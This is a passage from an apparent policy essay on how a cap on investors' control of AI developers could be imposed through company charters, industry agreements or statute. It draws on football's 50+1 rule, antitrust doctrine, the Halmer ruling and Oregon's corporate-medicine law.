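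Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and there were other reasons for Unilever's share price to move. Fried also worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But the warning is fair, since a committee can misjudge a risk and drive the developer's best safety researchers to a less careful rival. The Ben & Jerry's directors were also in a particularly weak position because Unilever controlled finance and operations and could bypass them. That is an argument for giving a holding body a few complete powers instead of a vague share in many.

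Denmark has a better way to remove bad guardians than a shareholder vote. Its foundation authority can dismiss a foundation's board members for breaking the law or the foundation's charter, but it cannot overrule the company's business decisions. Oversight by a similar authority would make a holding body accountable to someone besides itself without giving investors a way to abolish it.

Investors might still favor developers without a cap, but so far they have not avoided those that limit investors' control, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both raised large sums in 2026. If investors see a one-in-ten chance of a halt that would cut a company's value by a fifth, they should pay about 2% less for its shares. A fast-growing developer can afford that discount, though it would grow if a committee started to halt models often.

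Losing business is a more serious problem than the price of capital. Fried and Reiter expect developers without guardians to take up any profitable work that a developer with guardians abandons, so guardians at one or two companies would do society little good. They are probably too pessimistic about a short delay to fix a specific fault, which protects the developer's own users whatever its rivals do. They are largely right about a long halt, unless the same terms apply to the rivals.

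Finally, no existing membership could represent the public. A football club's members chose to join, know the team and live with the consequences. An AI model may affect billions of people, most of whom have never heard of the company that made it. Academies and consumer groups do not represent them, and neither do five people picked by lottery, probably from a single country.

The draft asks only for a group that investors would find hard to buy, pressure or replace. Its members would need their own technical staff to avoid depending on management's account of the risks. A budget of $20 million a year would be less than 0.1% of the invented developer's revenue. But somebody still has to decide which academies and consumer groups choose the members. If the developer decides, it can pick friendly organizations, much as Red Bull picked its club's first seven members.

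## Who could impose such a cap: charter, industry agreement or statute

German football clubs obey the 50+1 rule because the league association can refuse a licence to a club that breaks it, leaving the club without opponents. AI developers need chips, electricity and customers, but they don't need one another's permission to sell a model, so a developer that handed control to its investors could carry on as before. A cap would therefore have to come from the developer's own charter, an agreement among developers or a legislature, and each of these would need some other way to enforce it.

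### A company binds itself

A charter is the easiest place to put a cap. A developer needs only its own shareholders' approval, and competition law places few limits on a company that makes this choice alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited their investors this way.

Delaware courts read a charter as a contract between a company and its shareholders, so a shareholder can sue if the directors ignore it, but users of the company's AI models and people the models might harm cannot. The right to sue therefore belongs mostly to people who would gain from a breach. If a developer broke its charter by selling a cloud company a veto over release dates for $10 billion, the other shareholders would own part of a company with $10 billion more in the bank, and few of them would sue to reverse the deal.

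The holding body in the draft terms therefore needs its own share, as OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust have, and a budget for lawyers. Delaware courts can quickly decide who a company's rightful directors are, which would help if the company refused to seat the holding body's candidates. A dispute over a secret side agreement would take much longer. An enforcer outside the company also helps, such as the two attorneys general in OpenAI's case.

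By default, amending a Delaware charter requires only the board's approval and a majority of the votes. A charter can set a higher threshold, and shareholders then need that same higher majority to remove it. It can also require the holding body's consent to amendments.

Even a consent requirement can fail if its wording is too narrow. Delaware law treats amendments and mergers as separate procedures, so a company could leave its charter alone and merge with an empty company whose charter has no cap. In 1989 preferred shareholders of Warner Communications lost their claim to a separate vote on a merger that would change their rights. Preferred shareholders of Avatex won a similar case in 1998 because the company's charter required their consent to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Since 2022 a simple majority vote has been enough to move a Delaware company to another state,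 so the consent requirement should cover moves too.

A carefully drafted charter can be hard to undo. But it binds only the company that adopts it, and the developers most willing to adopt a strict cap probably need it least.

### Developers agree to refuse investor control

If the five largest developers agreed not to let outside investors choose their boards or veto safety decisions, none of them would lose funding to a rival that offered investors more power. This makes an industry agreement attractive, but competition authorities would examine it closely for the same reason.

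In the EU, a safety aim could justify the agreement only if a court did not treat the agreement as a restriction by object. The Federal Cartel Office found that the 50+1 rule was not such a restriction, partly because registered associations are central to German football. AI developers have no comparable tradition. But their agreement would not fix prices or limit output, and investors could still buy shares and collect profits. A court would more likely than not treat it as a restriction by effect.

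The developers would then have to show that the cap serves safety and goes no further than necessary. Judges who accepted lawyers' independence and clean sport as legitimate aims would presumably accept preventing catastrophes as one too. Evidence would be harder to provide, because there is no documented case of an investor reversing a decision to delay or stop a model. A narrow agreement that protected only the safety committee would be easier to defend than one that barred investors from electing any directors.

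In their article on football, Bien and Becker also point out that the Dutch bar, whose ban on partnerships with accountants survived in 2002, was a public body with legal power to regulate its profession, while a sports association is a private organization. A group of AI companies would be private too. That difference can't be decisive, since the European Court of Justice later applied the same defence to private sports federations. But AI developers who wrote rules for themselves, with no public body involved, would have a weaker claim to that defence than the bar or the federations.

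American law is less receptive to safety arguments. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without hearing any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause in AI development looks like a limit on output, but courts would probably judge an ownership cap under the rule of reason, since every developer could go on training and selling as much as it liked.

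An industry agreement to cap outside ownership could lose an antitrust challenge, because developers compete for capital and would be agreeing to limit the stakes they offer investors in return. A former owner of the New England Patriots sued the National Football League over its policy against selling shares in teams to the public. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that the policy harmed competition for stakes in teams, but it ordered a new trial because of errors in the first.

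The developers also could not count on a safety defence. Felstead recounts that an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to such a defence for AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

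The developers' best argument in an American court might therefore be about competition rather than safety. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell AI models and also invest in companies that make them. An agreement that kept them from controlling their rivals would arguably protect competition, which is the kind of benefit courts can consider under the rule of reason. This argument would not justify capping a pension fund's stake, so the agreement would have to apply only to strategic investors.

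The legal risk of an industry agreement also depends on its form. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, higher if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if they all bind themselves to one another. For an ownership cap, an independent body could publish standard terms and certify developers that adopt them, and customers and insurers could then ask for the certificate. This would be fairly safe legally, but a developer could ignore it with few consequences. If the certified companies tried to add a penalty, for example by refusing to buy from any chipmaker that supplied uncertified developers, they would be organizing a boycott.

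Congress could make an exception for some industry agreements. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce specified security risks, if they notify the Justice Department first. The exemption probably would not cover an ownership cap, which limits investors rather than the development or release of AI. The companies would also have to prove that reducing risk was their only substantial purpose, which would be hard for founders whose own jobs are protected by shutting out investors.

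Without an exemption, developers could still ask the antitrust authorities to review an agreement in advance. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and the Justice Department has since asked for public comments on new ones. Omeed Assefi, its acting antitrust chief, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Just Security objects that a formal review often takes months, which is too slow when companies need to work together on an urgent threat. That delay would matter little for a permanent ownership rule.

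Felstead's cleanest solution for pauses is a statute, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. This holds for ownership as well.

### The Halmer ruling

European law leaves legislatures considerable room to keep investors out of a profession. The leading case began in March 2021, when Daniel Halmer, the founder of a small Bavarian law firm, transferred 51 of its 100 shares to SIVE, an Austrian company that was not a law firm. German law at the time reserved shares in law firms for lawyers and members of a few related professions, and required shareholders to work in the firm. The Munich bar association revoked the firm's registration.

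Halmer had tried to separate investment from control through its articles, which allowed only lawyers to manage the firm and forbade shareholders to influence them through instructions or threats. Dismissing a director without serious reasons required a unanimous vote, so SIVE could not do it alone. The Bavarian court that heard the case doubted whether a complete ban on investors was necessary when the articles already protected the lawyers.

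In *Halmer Rechtsanwaltsgesellschaft UG v Rechtsanwaltskammer München* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the ban on outside investors restricted the free movement of capital and deprived law firms of money that could help them grow. The court upheld the ban because it protected clients and the administration of justice. It reasoned that an investor dissatisfied with its return might press the firm to cut costs or look for a certain type of client, and that the threat of withdrawing its money was enough to give it influence, even if only indirect. A state may therefore conclude that safeguards in a firm's articles would not work in practice.

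This reasoning goes further than a control cap. SIVE owned most of the capital but had given up the usual powers of a majority owner, and the court still let Germany treat its investment as a danger. 1860 Munich's dependence on Hasan Ismaik suggests that the worry is realistic. But a leading AI developer, unlike a law firm, can't get by with little outside capital. A legislature that applied the reasoning in *Halmer* in full would protect developers from their investors but leave them unable to train large models.

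The court also did not say whether a state may let investors own shares without voting rights. The Bavarian court had asked about a German provision of that kind, but that provision applied mainly to temporary situations, such as the death of a lawyer who owned shares, and no such situation had arisen at Halmer's firm.

Bien and Becker deny that the ruling helps the 50+1 rule. The case concerned the free movement of capital and the freedom to set up a business, so the judges did not have to decide whether the ban was a restriction by object under competition law. The German parliament passed the ban, whereas the 50+1 rule comes from a private association with a monopoly. Bien and Becker also consider independent lawyers far more important to a democracy than fans' participation in football.

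The first two points are sound, and together they make a good case for a statute over an industry agreement. A parliament that capped investors' control of AI developers would be in Germany's position in *Halmer*, not the league association's. The third point would probably not be an obstacle either, if the cap were meant to prevent a disaster.

A single EU country would still have less freedom to restrict ownership of AI companies than Germany had with law firms. The court gave Germany wide discretion partly because the EU has no common rules of conduct for lawyers. The EU's AI Act does set common rules for general-purpose AI models, so an ownership rule would more naturally come from the EU. The judges also contrasted investors, who seek only profit, with lawyers, who answer to a professional code. That contrast does not apply well to an AI founder who has billions of dollars in stock and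 no such code.

### Doctors and the companies that manage them

American states have long tried to keep companies from controlling doctors. Thirty-three of them read their medical licensing laws as a ban on the corporate practice of medicine, according to The Source on Healthcare's *The Corporate Practice of Medicine*. The American Medical Association supports these bans, while the Federal Trade Commission has opposed them as anticompetitive. Oregon requires physicians to own the majority interest in a corporation that practises medicine, except for hospitals and some rural clinics, according to a summary for the Oregon Legislature.

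Investors found a way around this through management companies, which originally handled billing and other office work for doctors. *The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine* (Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how these companies began to assemble groups of practices and negotiate with insurers for them. A doctor owns the practice on paper and often also holds a post at the management company. A separate agreement restricts the sale of the doctor's shares, so the company can have a say in who owns the practice next. The doctor keeps every vote, much as Hannover's parent club did, but the contracts determine how the practice runs.

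Private equity firms bought 484 health care businesses in 2021, up from 75 in 2012, according to a study cited in *Behind Oregon's first-in-nation law curbing corporate medicine* (Henry, 2026). Zhu, Rooke-Ley and Fuse Brown (2023) argued for stronger bans in *A Doctrine in Name Only*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but acknowledged that corporate owners can bring capital and financial stability.

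Oregon passed a much stricter law in 2025, which *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. A management company may not own most of a medical practice it manages, vote the practice's shares or generally control their sale. It also may not exercise "de facto control", which the law defines as having the final say over any of a list of decisions, including hiring and dismissing doctors, staffing levels, clinical standards and prices. The company can still give advice and do the accounts.

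A similar list of protected decisions would suit AI developers better than a cap on the percentage of votes. An investor or supplier could advise on anything but could not have the final word on safety tests, release dates, safety team staffing or the appointment of people who can order a stop. Oregon treats its ban on de facto control as more important than its limit on ownership. It lets telemedicine companies without a clinic in the state own a majority of a practice, but still bars them from de facto control.

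Oregon also voided many of the agreements that stop doctors from joining a competitor or criticizing the companies they work with. New management arrangements had to comply from January 2026, and most existing ones have until 2029. The state attorney general can enforce the law, and private parties can sue for damages and legal fees.

Private enforcement quickly proved useful. PeaceHealth, a hospital system, planned to replace a local group of 41 emergency doctors with ApolloMD, an Atlanta management company. The doctors would formally be employed by a new Oregon company whose only owner was an Illinois physician with ties to ApolloMD. The local group sued in April 2026. The judge doubted that the plan complied with the law and noted that the parties had no written contracts. On 6 May, before any ruling, PeaceHealth dropped ApolloMD and said it would renew the local doctors' contract at two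 hospitals (Eckert, 2026, *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan*).

Ben Bowman, who drafted the law, said it had worked. It probably contributed, but the governor had also pressed PeaceHealth to change course, and thousands of people had signed a petition. Because the case settled, no court has decided when advice becomes de facto control. California and Vermont have passed similar laws, according to Michigan Public (2026), so courts there may settle the question.

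The local doctors had a reason to sue because they were about to lose their contract. Few people have the same motive when an investor pressures an AI developer. A rival might sue, but partly to cause trouble. Safety staff would be better placed to sue, since they might see the pressure firsthand, but they would need protection from dismissal and someone to pay their lawyers. An AI statute would also need to specify who should hold control instead of investors. In medicine, licensed doctors fill that role, but AI researchers have no equivalent license.

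### What AI laws say about ownership

No American AI statute in force or due to take effect by January 2027 appears to cap investors' control of a developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Ownership matters under SB 53 mainly for measuring a developer's size, since the revenue of affiliated companies is added to the developer's own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

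These laws could still support a cap. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance in a published framework, and a legislature could require that description to cover investors' consent rights. An Illinois auditor could check for side agreements. Both changes would be modest and would expose the kind of term that British regulators found only by investigating.

California's AB 501 came closer to regulating control in 2025. The bill would have blocked OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, but its author later replaced the text with provisions on aircraft liens.

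The nearest thing to a cap in existing American law is a 2018 statute on foreign investment. It lets a federal committee review even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the stake comes with a board seat, access to important technical information or a say in key decisions. This sensible definition of influence covers much more than votes. But the statute does not cover investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, because they are American.

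Any statute would also have to deal with developers that have no outside investor to cap. Google owns its AI laboratory outright. A law that stopped Google from controlling Anthropic but left it in full control of Gemini would put the stricter rule on the more independent company. Requiring every large developer, whoever owns it, to have a protected safety committee would avoid this.

### Finding a substitute for the league's licence

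A fine would not be enough. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would hardly deter an investor with billions at stake. Legislators could choose stronger sanctions.

| Sanction | What the company or investor loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The right to train or sell large models | A government may not dare to refuse a leading developer |
| Public procurement | Government contracts | It has no hold on a developer that can do without them |
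| Stock exchange rule | The listing | It does not reach private companies |
| Suspension of votes | The investor's votes above the limit | It does not reach contracts |

Making an ownership cap a condition of a licence would come closest to the football rule. The United States already combines licensing with ownership limits in banking. A company that holds at least 25% of a class of a bank's voting shares, or otherwise has a controlling influence over the bank, generally needs the Federal Reserve's approval and must stay out of most non-financial business. The law was written partly to keep banking separate from commerce, a concern similar to the one about strategic investors in AI. But refusing a licence to a leading AI developer would be as hard as expelling Bayern Munich from the Bundesliga, because it would cut off the developer's customers and help its competitors abroad.

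A government could start more easily with procurement, because it can choose its suppliers without regulating everyone else. The Pentagon already does something similar with foreign-owned contractors that handle classified work. One arrangement is a proxy agreement, in which the foreign owner keeps its financial interest but hands most of its votes to government-approved American citizens. The owner typically keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale of the business. An agency that buys AI models could ask for the same separation between strategic investors and safety decisions. Its influence would depend on how much a developer relies on public contracts, so it would have little over one that sells mainly to consumers.

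Stock exchanges are a poor choice to impose a cap because they compete for listings, and their rules can get in the way of one. Both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq bar listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights unequally, and they cite capped voting plans as an example. A company can go public with unequal votes but would struggle to add a cap later, so OpenAI would have to settle the terms of any cap before it lists. The Securities and Exchange Commission cannot easily force the exchanges to change their rules, since an appeals court struck down the commission's own rule on shareholder voting in 1990.

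Suspending an investor's votes would be the most precise penalty for breaking the limit, because it punishes the investor without affecting the developer's customers. A regulator could also make any forbidden consent right in a contract unenforceable. A chip supplier could still threaten to withhold its chips, so a legislature that wanted to prevent that would have to regulate the supply contract too. For example, it could require a year's notice before a supplier cuts off a developer that has stopped a model on safety grounds.
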